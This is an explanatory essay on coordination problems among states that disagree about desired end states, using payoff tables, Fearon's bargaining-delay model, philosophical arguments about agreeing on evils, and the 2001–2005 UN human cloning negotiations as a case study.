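# Coordination problems where actors disagree about the desired end state

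## What is the difference between agreeing on a danger and agreeing on a destination?

A coordination problem arises when several actors would all do better if they fit their choices together than if each chose alone. Political scientists have studied such problems mainly among states, which have no government above them to settle disputes or punish broken promises. Some of these problems start from a danger that everyone wants to avoid, such as nuclear war or severe climate change. Others start from a change that powerful actors want to bring about, though they disagree about the end state, or the lasting condition of the world that the change should lead to. Advanced artificial intelligence has features of both.

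Suppose two nuclear-armed states each fear that the other will mistake a rocket test for an attack. Neither would gain from the resulting war, and both would welcome almost any arrangement that let them check an alarm before responding. Their officials may distrust one another, but they want the same thing from talks. Now suppose the same two states are developing a new technology, and each wants to write the rules for its use worldwide. Both may agree that two incompatible sets of rules would be harmful, but still disagree about whose rules to adopt. One of them may think a world under the other's rules would be worse than a world with no common rules.

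Game theory makes the difference precise. A game has players, who each choose an action, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible result. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Players choose actions, not outcomes. The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), calls this point the source of much confusion. Two governments can therefore each act sensibly and still end up in a war that neither intended.

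### Three payoff tables

In each table below, the first number in a cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The numbers are illustrative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two states might be deciding whether to limit their arsenals or keep building them.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by building (4 instead of 3 if B limits, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds). The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual limits. The two states agree that mutual limits would be an improvement. Their problem is enforcement, because each would be tempted to break an agreement after making it.

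A treaty for this situation has to define cheating and give each side a way to detect it. Repetition can also help, because a state that expects to meet its partner again has a reason to protect future cooperation. In *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of research on international institutions, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) add that reputation can help too, because a state that cheats under agreed rules becomes a less welcome partner elsewhere. Stein doubted that repetition alone would help much, since states can disappear and the stakes are often too high for a state to risk being the only one that complies.

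The game Battle of the Sexes takes its name from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Here, the players are two states choosing rules for a new technology.

| | B adopts A's rules | B adopts B's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts A's rules | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts B's rules | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The cells where the two states' rules don't match are worth 0 to both. They are a shared aversion, an outcome that every party ranks below the available alternatives. Either common set of rules is an equilibrium. If both states have adopted B's rules, for example, A would only fall from 1 to 0 by going back to its own, so cheating is a minor worry. The states have a distributional conflict, which means they disagree about which of several mutually acceptable agreements to adopt because each agreement favours a different party.

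That conflict can do damage before any agreement exists. If the two states must choose at the same moment without talking, the game has a further equilibrium in which each sticks to its own rules with probability two-thirds. They then fail to match five times in nine, and each averages two-thirds of a point, less than the 1 point it would get if both used the other state's rules. If both followed the result of a coin toss, each would average 1.5 points.

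Stein gives the example of two cars arriving at a crossroads at the same time. Both drivers want to avoid a collision or a standstill, but each wants to go first. A rule could favour a type of driver, so that Cadillacs always go before Volkswagens, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". Or it could favour a position, such as the car on the right, so that everyone goes first some of the time.

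The last table differs from Battle of the Sexes only in that living under the other state's rules is worth −1 instead of 1. We can call this the rival-futures game.

| | B adopts A's rules | B adopts B's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts A's rules | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts B's rules | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |

Now each state does best by insisting on its own rules whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has no common rules. No cell gives both states more than 0. Inspectors would have no agreement to verify, and a convention like keeping to the right would not survive, because the disadvantaged state would gain by leaving it.

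The parties may still be able to reach a deal if they can change the game. A coin toss would give each state an average of half a point, which beats 0. But the loser would then have to accept −1 when it could walk away with 0, so enforcement would again be a serious problem. Taking turns has the same average and the further weakness that if the first end state lasts, there is no second turn. Compensation is more promising. If A could give B something worth 1.5 in exchange for adopting A's rules, both would gain half a point. Whether such a payment exists depends on what B objects to, because no payment can offset some objections.

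A larger danger also changes the game. Suppose failing to agree now risks a war worth −3 to each state, instead of leaving both at 0. Each would then accept the other's rules at −1 if it had to, and the rival-futures game would become a harsh version of Battle of the Sexes. Fear of war would give both states a reason to settle, but they would still be just as divided over the terms, and the state more willing to risk war could exploit the other's fear.

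### Common interests and common aversions

Stein first set out his classification in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), an article about why self-interested states bind themselves to joint rules. He distinguished two situations in which they have reason to do so. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the standard case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, states acting separately reach an equilibrium that all of them like less than some other outcome. They escape it through what Stein called collaboration, which uses formal obligations and monitoring. Examples include the arms limitation agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and the market-sharing rules of the International Coffee Agreement.

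In a dilemma of common aversions, each state's best action depends on what the others do. The states do not all prefer the same outcome, but there is at least one they all want to avoid. They avoid it by coordinating, which requires much less formal organization. Stein argued that a coordination rule enforces itself once established, because a state that departs from it immediately hurts itself. A state that departs anyway does so openly, accepting the harm in the hope of forcing the others to adopt a different rule.

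Stein's class of "common aversions" includes disagreements over the solution, although the name could suggest that it covers only shared dangers, such as accidental war, and not arguments about the future. The two drivers at the crossroads and the two states in Battle of the Sexes both belong to this class. The parties are indifferent between the solutions only in the easiest cases, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

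Some shared dangers also fall outside the class. Herders who share a pasture all fear losing the grass, but Stein placed overgrazing among the common interests because ruin is not the worst result for any one herder. Each would rather join in using up the pasture than hold back while the others use it up, so the herders are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Accidental war, in the simple form described above, is closer to a game called Assurance. Both players prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each will hold back only if it is confident that the other will too. The political scientist Michael Zürn, whose work Hasenclever and colleagues review, placed the superpowers' arrangements for preventing inadvertent war in this category. Each superpower needed information about the other's intentions more than it needed a way to punish the other. Stein thought that players in an Assurance game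 who know each other's preferences will reach the outcome they both prefer without joint rules. Zürn answered that players in secretive, high-stakes relationships often do not know each other's preferences.

The rival-futures game falls outside both of Stein's classes. There is no outcome that both parties prefer to the equilibrium, and they share no aversion, since each would rather have no agreement than the other's preferred future. On Stein's reasoning, they have no basis for joint rules until something changes their payoffs. For disputes about end states, this is the most important gap in his classification, because his theory explains how states reach deals that benefit everyone, and these parties see no such deal available.

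### The neglect of disputes over terms

For some years after Stein's article, scholars of international cooperation focused mostly on cheating. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised a "mistaken tendency" to treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as the single problem of cooperation. He compared it with a coordination game, varying the number of strategies, rounds and players and the distribution of power. He found that the two games had different implications for how stable and adaptable institutions would be and what role a dominant state would play in them. He offered the coordination model to complement the Prisoner's Dilemma, not to replace it.

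Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). He argued that states in these fields were mostly disputing which point to choose along the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no party can gain unless another loses. The usual economic account instead traces failed cooperation to poor information and weak monitoring, problems that better institutions can solve to everyone's benefit.

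His cases differ in how much was at stake and how evenly power was spread. Until the 1970s, states divided the radio spectrum with little conflict because they cared mainly about avoiding results that were bad for all. Later they still agreed on what to avoid but wanted different solutions, and bargaining power largely determined which one they adopted. Where states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing, no common rules developed and the stronger states did as they pleased. The disputes usually began after a new technology changed which states were strong.

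Krasner has good evidence that states fought over distribution but weaker evidence that the results lay on the Pareto frontier, since states can waste part of a benefit while fighting over how to divide it. In *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, Sebenius (1992) accepted that states had fought over the terms. But he pointed out that Krasner would have to show that no other rules could have made everyone better off, which is hard to believe of arrangements with so much strife and waste.

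Fearon observed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that empirical researchers had continued to model most issues as repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, even after Snidal's and Krasner's work. He also cited Krasner's complaint that Battle of the Sexes was "hardly noted at all as a possible payoff matrix" in the field.

### Facts, values and power

A payoff table shows how the parties rank the outcomes but not why. The reasons matter because two disputes with identical payoffs can need quite different remedies. For example, Battle of the Sexes became the rival-futures game when B's payoff from living under A's rules fell from 1 to −1, and that drop could have at least three causes.

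B might disagree with A about facts. Suppose B still expects a benefit of 1 from A's rules but sees a 50 per cent chance that they will permit an accident that would reduce its payoff by 4 points. Its expected payoff is 1 − 0.5 × 4, or −1. If new evidence persuaded B that the chance was only 10 per cent, its expected payoff would rise to 0.6 and B would again prefer A's rules to none. The break-even probability is 25 per cent, so research that lowered B's estimate below that would reopen the negotiation.

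B might instead disagree about values. It may understand what life under A's rules would be like and still object, because the rules permit something B thinks is wrong or forbid something it cares about. Better forecasts would not help and might strengthen the objection. The parties would have to look for compensation or some way to live under different rules.

The disagreement may also be about who will hold power. B may find A's rules tolerable as written but fear that adopting them would leave A strong enough to rewrite them later. In that case, limiting what A could do with its position might persuade B when changing the rules would not.

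A concern with relative position can have the same effect without any such fear. Stein notes that parties who care only about the gap between their own gains and their rival's have no common interest to protect. If the players in Battle of the Sexes count only that gap, the agreement worth 2 to A and 1 to B becomes worth +1 to A and −1 to B, while the mismatch stays at 0. Each side now prefers no agreement to the other's preferred agreement, although the rules are the same.

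These sources of disagreement correspond roughly to the schools of thought that Hasenclever and colleagues describe, which explain international rules by interests, power or knowledge. They are hard to separate in a live negotiation. Sebenius stresses that negotiators often start without knowing their own payoffs and have to learn them, and he regards power and knowledge as inseparable in bargaining. Experts who share a belief also form a coalition, which gains influence as more governments accept that belief. A government that objects to a rival's rules for reasons of power has an obvious motive to present its objection as technical.

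A single issue can involve all three games at once, as radio did. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so states wanted to divide the spectrum, but each wanted a good share of it, as in Battle of the Sexes. Countries registered the frequencies they claimed, and others sometimes broadcast on them anyway, which created a modest enforcement problem. States also disagreed about the basic principles of broadcasting itself, and no common rules followed. Fearon objects to sorting issues into separate games, because states usually have to bargain over terms and then enforce them.

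The mixture can also change over time. Stein reports that as the number of independent countries grew and the airwaves filled, some newcomers came to see being kept off the air as the worst result, and preferred to jam a frequency in the hope that the other station would give up. Stein reclassified their problem as a dilemma of common interests, which implies that some planned division of the spectrum would still have left everyone better off than jamming. Without such a division, the newcomers and the established broadcasters would have been playing the rival-futures game.

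## Is it easier to agree on what is bad than on what is good?

Several philosophers have argued that people tend to agree more about which outcomes are worst than about which are best. People who could never agree on the best society may still agree that famine, torture and war are terrible. If so, rivals who want different end states could still cooperate a good deal to prevent outcomes they all want to avoid, without agreeing on which future to pursue.

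### The case for starting with evils

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence* (1948) that people can agree more easily on what is bad than on what an ideal society would be. He advised reformers to attack concrete evils such as poverty, epidemics and illiteracy directly, and to give up working towards a blueprint for an ideal society. He reasoned that people can use science to work out how to reach an end, but not to choose the end. Argument helps when people disagree about ideals, but it will not always settle the dispute, which he compared to a quarrel between religions. An ideal society also takes a long time to build, and people's ideals may change along the way. Popper concluded that the planners would have to suppress criticism and rival ideals to keep the project on course, and that this would lead to violence.

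Karl Popper thought evils were easier to discuss than ideal societies because people experience evils here and now. Those who are not poor, ill or at war meet others who are, and can listen to their claims and weigh them impartially. He argued that we know ideal societies only from our own dreams and "the dreams of our poets and prophets".

Popper compares concrete evils with abstract goods, so his examples differ in concreteness as well as in whether they are good or bad. People also tend to agree on concrete goods, such as a clean well, while abstract evils, such as oppression or the violation of human dignity, can divide them as sharply as any ideal. Some of the agreement Popper noticed may therefore come from concreteness rather than badness. His explanation also fits new technologies poorly, because nobody has yet lived through their worst dangers. People have to imagine those dangers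 much as they imagine a utopia, though past accidents may help.

The political theorist Judith Shklar gave the idea a narrower form in *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989). She thought cruelty was the greatest evil, one that everyone knows and would avoid if they could, but she offered no highest good for all political actors to pursue. By cruelty she meant the strong deliberately inflicting pain on the weak to get something they want, together with the fear this inspires. Governments have unusual power to be cruel, so she argued for strict limits on what they may do. People with very different religions and ambitions have reason to accept such limits, since any of them could become a victim.

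This argument requires people to rank cruelty as the worst evil, not just to agree that it is bad, and many would rank something else first. Shklar recognised this difficulty in *Ordinary Vices* (1984), where she pointed out that putting cruelty first breaks with religious traditions in which the worst acts are offences against God. Someone who believes that a practice kills beings with full human rights may also accept a good deal of coercion to stop it.

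The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can recognise an injustice without agreeing on what perfect justice would be. We can tell which of two peaks is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world. Likewise, people could see that slavery was intolerable and campaign to abolish it without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

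Sen imagined three children quarrelling over a flute. Only Anne can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each child's claim rests on a serious principle, and Sen thought impartial people might never agree on who should get it. They can still rank many other pairs of options by accepting only the rankings that all their principles support.

Suppose one person ranks three policies x, y, z and another ranks them y, x, z. Both put z last, so they can rule it out while still disagreeing about the best. But comparing rankings in this way doesn't favour agreement about bad outcomes. If the second person's ranking were x, z, y, the two would agree on the best policy and disagree about the worst. Sen shows that people can act on partial agreement, but whether they agree about the worst options depends on the people and the issue.

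The philosopher A. John Simmons objected in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that such comparisons can mislead people who have no view of the final goal. A climber who always chooses the higher of two nearby peaks may end up further from the highest one. This matters most when a choice is hard to reverse, because the quickest way to remove one injustice may prevent a better arrangement later. Sen's defenders can answer that people who disagree about the final goal cannot use it as a common guide.

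### Minimising suffering and nothing else

Popper had also suggested that ethics would be clearer if it demanded the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied with the example of a ruler who controls a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering people would otherwise experience before dying naturally, so a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would all call this wicked. A theory that also counts happiness can explain why, since many of the people killed would have had a lot of it. The philosopher Simon Knutsson traces the argument back to Ingemar Hedenius, who used it in Swedish in 1955 against his own moral theory.

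Popper had two other principles, which Smart summarised as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who kills everyone presumably breaks both. Smart answered that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and extinction would leave nobody to be miserable. Popper could insist that freedom from tyranny matters in itself, but then he would no longer be asking people only to minimise suffering.

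Smart accepted that people agree more readily on evils than on goods, and counted this as an advantage of Popper's rule in politics. His example is a warning against inferring too much from that agreement. Two parties who both think suffering is bad may also think other things matter, and most would add extinction to their list of evils. Once the list has several items, they must decide how much of one evil to accept to avoid another, which they may find as hard as choosing an ideal.

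### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different worldviews agree on some goods, such as health, wealth and autonomy. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons to think this agreement is shallow, mainly that these goods are useful for almost any aim. A person who wants to pray and a person who wants to win races both have reason to stay healthy, but we can infer little from this about what else they would agree on.

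MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the point with two theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, what matters is that people get what they want, whether or not they enjoy it. Supporters of both would normally cure a patient's illness. But as technology improves, the easy gains run out, and each group can design lives for exactly what it values. A life optimised for pleasure might become an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any meaningful preferences. A life optimised for satisfied preferences would be very different, and might include hard projects that bring little pleasure. Each group would see its preferred life as increasingly better than the other's, and might even think the other's was getting worse.

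Disease and poverty get in the way of almost every aim, so people could agree that they are bad while disagreeing about what is ultimately bad, just as they could with the goodness of health and wealth. If technology removed both evils, a hedonist would welcome the spread of blissful lives without desires, while someone who valued satisfied preferences might consider it a new evil. Severe pain is a better candidate for lasting agreement. Hedonists object to it directly, and people who value satisfied preferences can object because almost everyone who suffers it wants it to stop.

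Social pressure also makes moral views look more alike than they otherwise might. In 1890, when the US federal government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that seem close now may diverge with more reflection. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whatever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

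The walking comparison assumes that reflection does not lead people towards the same place, which is the point in dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society, and better evidence could lead them to agree. But people who agreed on every fact could still start from different values and choose different ways of reflecting on them. That is plausible, though nobody can yet observe what people would conclude after reflection on the scale MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine. They also set a demanding standard, which is that people agree closely enough to reach a future nearly as good as possible. Rivals who fell well short of that could still agree on much that they wanted to prevent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how such rivals might trade.

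One of the essay's examples is hard to reconcile with Popper's view. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say they seem to, this is an enormous present evil, yet people are far from agreeing that it is. Popper's argument relied on people meeting victims who could describe their suffering. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

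### Harm compared with what?

People who agree to avoid harm also have to agree on a baseline for measuring it, and their choice can decide whether they count something as harm. The baseline might be the present, what would have happened without a particular decision, or what each person has a right to expect.

Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year, and researchers have a cure they could release now. Releasing it now would carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills 10 million people, which amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Ten more years of testing would remove the risk, but the disease would kill 500,000 people in the meantime. Two people who accept these figures and want to avoid harm can still disagree about which deaths count as harm. Anyone who takes the present as the baseline will see no harm in waiting, because the disease was already killing people, and will want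 to avoid the 100,000 expected deaths from an accident. Anyone who takes a world with the cure as the baseline will count the 500,000 deaths from the disease as harm caused by waiting.

Neither baseline is a factual mistake. Many people believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which is a reason to measure from the present. But that baseline also suits those who find the present tolerable. For a patient with the disease, the present is the bad outcome, and every year of delay is a harm. Some people make the same argument against delaying advanced AI.

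This complicates the payoff tables, in which both states received 0 if they failed to agree. A party that finds the present intolerable would score that outcome below 0. Doing nothing until everyone agrees would not be neutral or cautious for that party, even if everyone else thought it was.

### The United Nations and human cloning

Talks at the United Nations between 2001 and 2005 tested many of these ideas, because nearly every state opposed reproductive cloning of humans. Both reproductive and research cloning start with an embryo that has the genetic makeup of another person. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb to develop into a baby. In research cloning, which delegates usually called therapeutic cloning, scientists destroy the embryo to obtain stem cells, which can grow into many types of tissue. Researchers hoped to use these cells against diseases that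 had no cure.

France and Germany launched an initiative for a treaty against reproductive cloning, and in December 2001 the United Nations General Assembly set up a committee to consider one. A working group discussed the question in September 2002, and its chairman reported that all speakers had firmly opposed reproductive cloning (United Nations, *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings*, 2002).

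France and Germany proposed to ban reproductive cloning first and discuss other kinds afterwards. They said the ban was urgent because some scientists had already announced attempts to produce a cloned child. To reassure governments that wanted a broader ban, they offered to state in the treaty that it did not authorise any other kind of cloning. States could also keep stricter national laws.

Spain wanted to ban reproductive and research cloning together. It argued that research cloning also exploits human embryos, which it thought deserved protection regardless of why they were made. It also argued that nobody could enforce a ban on only one kind, because laboratories use the same process for both until the last step. It feared that people would take a partial ban as tacit acceptance of research cloning. Delegates suggested several compromises, including a permanent ban on reproductive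 cloning with a temporary ban of up to five years on research cloning, but none ended the dispute.

By November 2002 the Assembly's legal committee was considering two draft resolutions. A second United Nations report under the same title names 22 sponsors for the narrower draft, including China, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France and Germany. The draft for a total ban had 37, including Spain, the United States, Italy, Costa Rica and many smaller states in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The committee acted on neither and postponed the matter for a year.

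It met the same deadlock in November 2003, when Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to put off the debate for two more years. The United Nations' *Action on Pending Drafts Not Taken* reports that India's delegate supported the motion because states agreed on banning reproductive cloning but not on how to do it, and that Uganda's delegate said the question could not wait. Uganda belonged to the Islamic group but sponsored the total ban. The motion passed by one vote. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

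When the debate resumed in October 2004, the two camps explained what they would refuse. The British delegate said his country would neither negotiate nor sign a treaty banning both kinds (United Nations, *Summary record of the 11th meeting*, 2005). The next day, the American delegate called a partial ban unacceptable because it would essentially authorise people to create embryos in order to destroy them (United Nations, *Summary record of the 12th meeting*, 2005). If both governments meant what they said, they ranked the possible results as follows.

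| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ban reproductive cloning only | No treaty | Ban both kinds |
| United States | Ban both kinds | No treaty | Ban reproductive cloning only |

These rankings match the rival-futures game, in which each side prefers no agreement to the one the other side wants. Both governments wanted to prevent cloned babies, and either treaty would have prohibited them. But each treaty would also have affected the dispute over research, which mattered more to both governments than the ban they agreed on. The delegates may have been bargaining, though. A government that privately preferred a partial ban to nothing might have called it unacceptable in the hope of getting a total ban.

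The two camps also measured harm from different baselines. South Korea's delegate said that research cloning could give hope to hundreds of millions of people with incurable diseases and injuries, and Japan's did not want to rule out research that might save lives. Both counted lost cures as a harm of a total ban. Costa Rica's delegate counted the destruction of embryos as the harm, and saw no essential difference between an embryo, a child and an adult. South Korea's delegate replied that the early embryos used in research did not yet represent human life. Delegates on both sides spoke of protecting human life and dignity, but they disagreed about whether this included embryos, which, like the chickens, could not speak for themselves.

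Better evidence might have narrowed part of the dispute. The United Kingdom required a licence for all embryo research and prohibited research on embryos more than 14 days old, and its delegate cited these rules as proof that a state could ban one kind of cloning without banning all of it. The Philippine delegate replied that if laboratories made millions of cloned embryos, at least one would reach a womb despite any regulation. The camps also disagreed about whether adult stem cells would work as well as embryonic ones. But no finding about stem cells could settle what people owe to an embryo, and Brazil's delegate did not expect the underlying ethical views to change soon.

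In November 2004 the committee gave up on both treaty drafts and turned to a non-binding declaration proposed by Italy. Even this divided the 191 member states, 84 of which voted for it when the General Assembly adopted it in March 2005.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal committee, November 2003: postpone the debate for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| Legal committee, February 2005: recommend the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
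| General Assembly, March 2005: adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

These counts appear in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002), an official history that covers events up to 2005 and lists how each state voted in the first and last votes.

In the declaration, the Assembly asked states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicted with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each camp could decide for itself which kinds conflicted. According to the United Nations account of the final session, Ethiopia's delegate welcomed a clear message against research that experiments on human life. South Africa's delegate, who abstained, thought the text allowed research cloning because the purpose of such cloning was to protect human life. The British delegate voted against the declaration because people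 could read it as a call for a total ban, and said it would not affect his country's support for stem cell research.

The votes are an imperfect guide to what governments thought about cloning. Norway and Canada prohibited both kinds at home but voted against the declaration, Norway because it lacked consensus. Spain, which had led the campaign for a total ban in 2002, now supported research cloning and also voted against. Germany voted in favour, but its delegate had said after the committee's vote that this was not a day to celebrate. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) quotes that delegate and Singapore's, who complained that opponents of research cloning had "hijacked" a concern that everyone shared.

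The talks are good evidence that states can all condemn something and still fail to sign a treaty against it, but weaker evidence about dangers that states could inflict on one another. A cloned baby in one country would not have threatened another country's security, and any government could ban the practice within its own borders, as several already had. Each camp therefore risked little by holding out for the treaty it wanted, whereas a failure to agree on how to prevent a nuclear war would do both sides far more harm.

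Votes between governments also do not show how far ordinary people agree. In 2004 the British delegate told the committee that more than 70 per cent of the British public supported research cloning in opinion polls, and that members of Parliament had backed the country's policy by three to one in a free vote. Those figures suggest that most people in one country could agree on a hoped-for use of cloning as well as on a feared one. Testing the general claim would require asking the same people about both kinds of future, described in equal detail. Comparing a war that kills millions with a perfectly just society would repeat the flaw in Popper's comparison. A fairer pair would be an epidemic that kills a million people and a vaccine that saves a million.

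## Why does disagreement about the outcome delay agreement?

The cloning talks failed, but many disputes over terms end in a treaty after years. Fearon built a model to explain the delay. It has two stages, because he thought states nearly always have to bargain over terms before they can enforce them. Governments can write an arms, trade or environmental treaty in many ways, and they will disagree about some of them. Most treaties also give somebody a reason to cheat.

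In the negotiations scholars have studied, reaching a deal often looks harder than enforcing it. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. But Fearon warns that these cases are a biased sample. Governments that expect cheating have little reason to negotiate seriously, so the talks that take place are mostly those where enforcement already looked manageable.

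### A contest of waiting

Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals, x and y. Each deal is a number between 0 and 1. State 1 receives that number every year, and State 2 receives 1 minus that number. Because x is larger than y, State 1 prefers x and State 2 prefers y. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.2, each state receives 0.8 a year from the deal it prefers and 0.2 from the other. Until they agree, State 1 loses c1 a year and State 2 loses c2. A state that loses little each year can wait longer, and in that sense has more power over the issue.

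The discount rate, r, is how quickly a payoff loses value the further away it is in time. At 5 per cent, a benefit 14 years away is worth half as much as the same benefit today, while at 1 per cent it would have to be 69 years away to lose half its value. A low rate therefore means that actors care more about later payoffs relative to present ones, which is called a long shadow of the future.

The states look ahead to what would happen after a deal. Each could cheat and collect a larger payoff, a, until the other noticed and responded. The time this takes is the detection lag. Both would then stop cooperating for good and go back to paying their costs. A state that receives z a year from the deal, and would lose c a year without it, does better by complying if

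r × detection lag ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat. Suppose cheating pays 1.5 a year and having no agreement costs 0.1. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a state receiving 0.2 will comply if its partner can catch it within about four years. With an equal split, both would comply even if detection took nine.

If neither deal would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously, and if only one would hold, they have nothing to argue about. Long delays arise when both would hold, because the states then enter a war of attrition, in which each decides how long to wait before accepting the deal it likes less. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this game in 1974 to study animal conflicts, and economists later applied it to price wars (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988, *The War of Attrition in Continuous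 Time with Complete Information*).

Suppose each state gets 0.8 a year under its preferred deal and 0.2 under the other, loses 0.1 for each year without agreement, and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. If State 1 wins, it gains an extra 0.6 a year forever, which has a present value of 0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 12. If it waits another year, it loses 0.3, made up of the 0.1 loss from delay and the 0.2 it forgoes by not conceding. State 1 would concede at once if it knew that State 2 never would, and would wait if it knew that State 2 was about to concede. The contest continues only if State 1 is indifferent between waiting and conceding, which requires State 2 to concede at a rate of 0.3 ÷ 12, or 2.5 per cent a year. State 1 must concede at the same rate to keep State 2 indifferent. The two rates add up to 5 per cent a year, so the average wait is 20 years.

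Fearon's general formula for the expected delay, if both deals are enforceable and neither state concedes at once, is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

| Deals x and y | Yearly cost to each state | Discount rate | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 5% | 20 years |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 5 | 5% | about 1.2 years |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 5% | about 1.8 years |

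These delays are averages, and individual disputes vary widely. When the expected delay is 20 years, half of all disputes end within 14 years, but about one in seven lasts more than 40. The payoffs are also invented, so the comparisons between rows are more informative than the specific numbers of years.

On average, the states gain nothing by waiting. State 1 is indifferent between conceding and waiting, so its expected payoff from the whole contest is worth no more than the 0.2 a year it could have received by conceding on the first day. A coin toss between the deals would have given each state an average of 0.5 a year. Other equilibria are less wasteful, including some in which one state concedes immediately because it is sure the other never will. The model does not determine which equilibrium the states will end up in.

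### Danger, distance and permanence

States agree sooner when they fear a stalemate. When the yearly loss from waiting rises from 0.1 to 5, the expected delay falls from 20 years to about 1.2. A yearly loss of 5 could represent a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that each state would count as a loss of 500. But the danger speeds agreement only if the states face it while they wait. If both expect it to become serious only in 30 years, they have little reason to concede now.

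In this example, narrowing the gap between the preferred futures shortens the delay nearly as much as making the stalemate 50 times more costly. With deals at 0.55 and 0.45 and the yearly cost still at 0.1, the delay is about 1.8 years. Winning is worth less, and the losing deal is good enough that a state gives up more by postponing it.

In the model, each state prefers either deal to none, so the formula does not apply to the rival-futures game, where neither state would ever concede. The waiting contest could begin only if both states came to fear something worse than conceding, such as a war. A shared danger may therefore have to be quite large before it affects the talks.

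Both states bargain harder when they expect a choice to be permanent. When future payoffs matter more (a longer "shadow of the future"), a deal is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats loses more when cooperation ends. But each state also has more reason to hold out for the deal it prefers, because that deal is worth more and waiting is easier to bear. The table shows both effects for deals of 0.8 and 0.2, with costs of 0.1 and a cheating payoff of 1.5.

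| Discount rate | Longest detection lag at which the deals hold | Expected delay before a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 months | 4 years |
| 5% | about 4 years | 20 years |
| 1% | about 21 years | 100 years |

For the states themselves, the 100-year wait is no worse than the 20-year one, because the delay grows in proportion to their patience and each expects the equivalent of 0.2 a year in both cases. The longer wait is worse for anyone who has to live through the stalemate and cares about it for its own sake.

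Fearon extended the argument to agreements that might not last. If states discount by 5 per cent a year, but events also have a 20 per cent chance each year of making the issue irrelevant, they would concede as readily as states with a discount rate of 25 per cent, because the prize might soon disappear. The opposite extreme is lock-in, an outcome that later people cannot practically reverse. Neither state can then expect another chance, so both have the strongest reason to hold out.

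A long shadow of the future normally helps enforcement, but lock-in can also weaken it. In Fearon's model, cheating is unattractive because the victim can retaliate, but some deals make one party so strong that the other no longer can. Fearon gives the example of a civil war in which the faction that gains power under a settlement could eliminate its opponents with a single betrayal. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* reports a laboratory experiment on a related problem. Players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and a higher chance of further rounds led to less efficient results. Unlike in Fearon's model, the cause was that players could not commit to treating each other well after the balance shifted. Both problems could occur together in a dispute over a permanent end state.

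### Allowing for compromise

The most doubtful assumption is that only two deals are possible. Rather than hold out over who gets 0.8 and who gets 0.2, the states could agree on 0.5 each, which would be far better for both than a long contest. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 model of alternating offers, fully informed bargainers reach such a compromise at once, however patient they are. The delay in the formula therefore depends on something preventing compromise.

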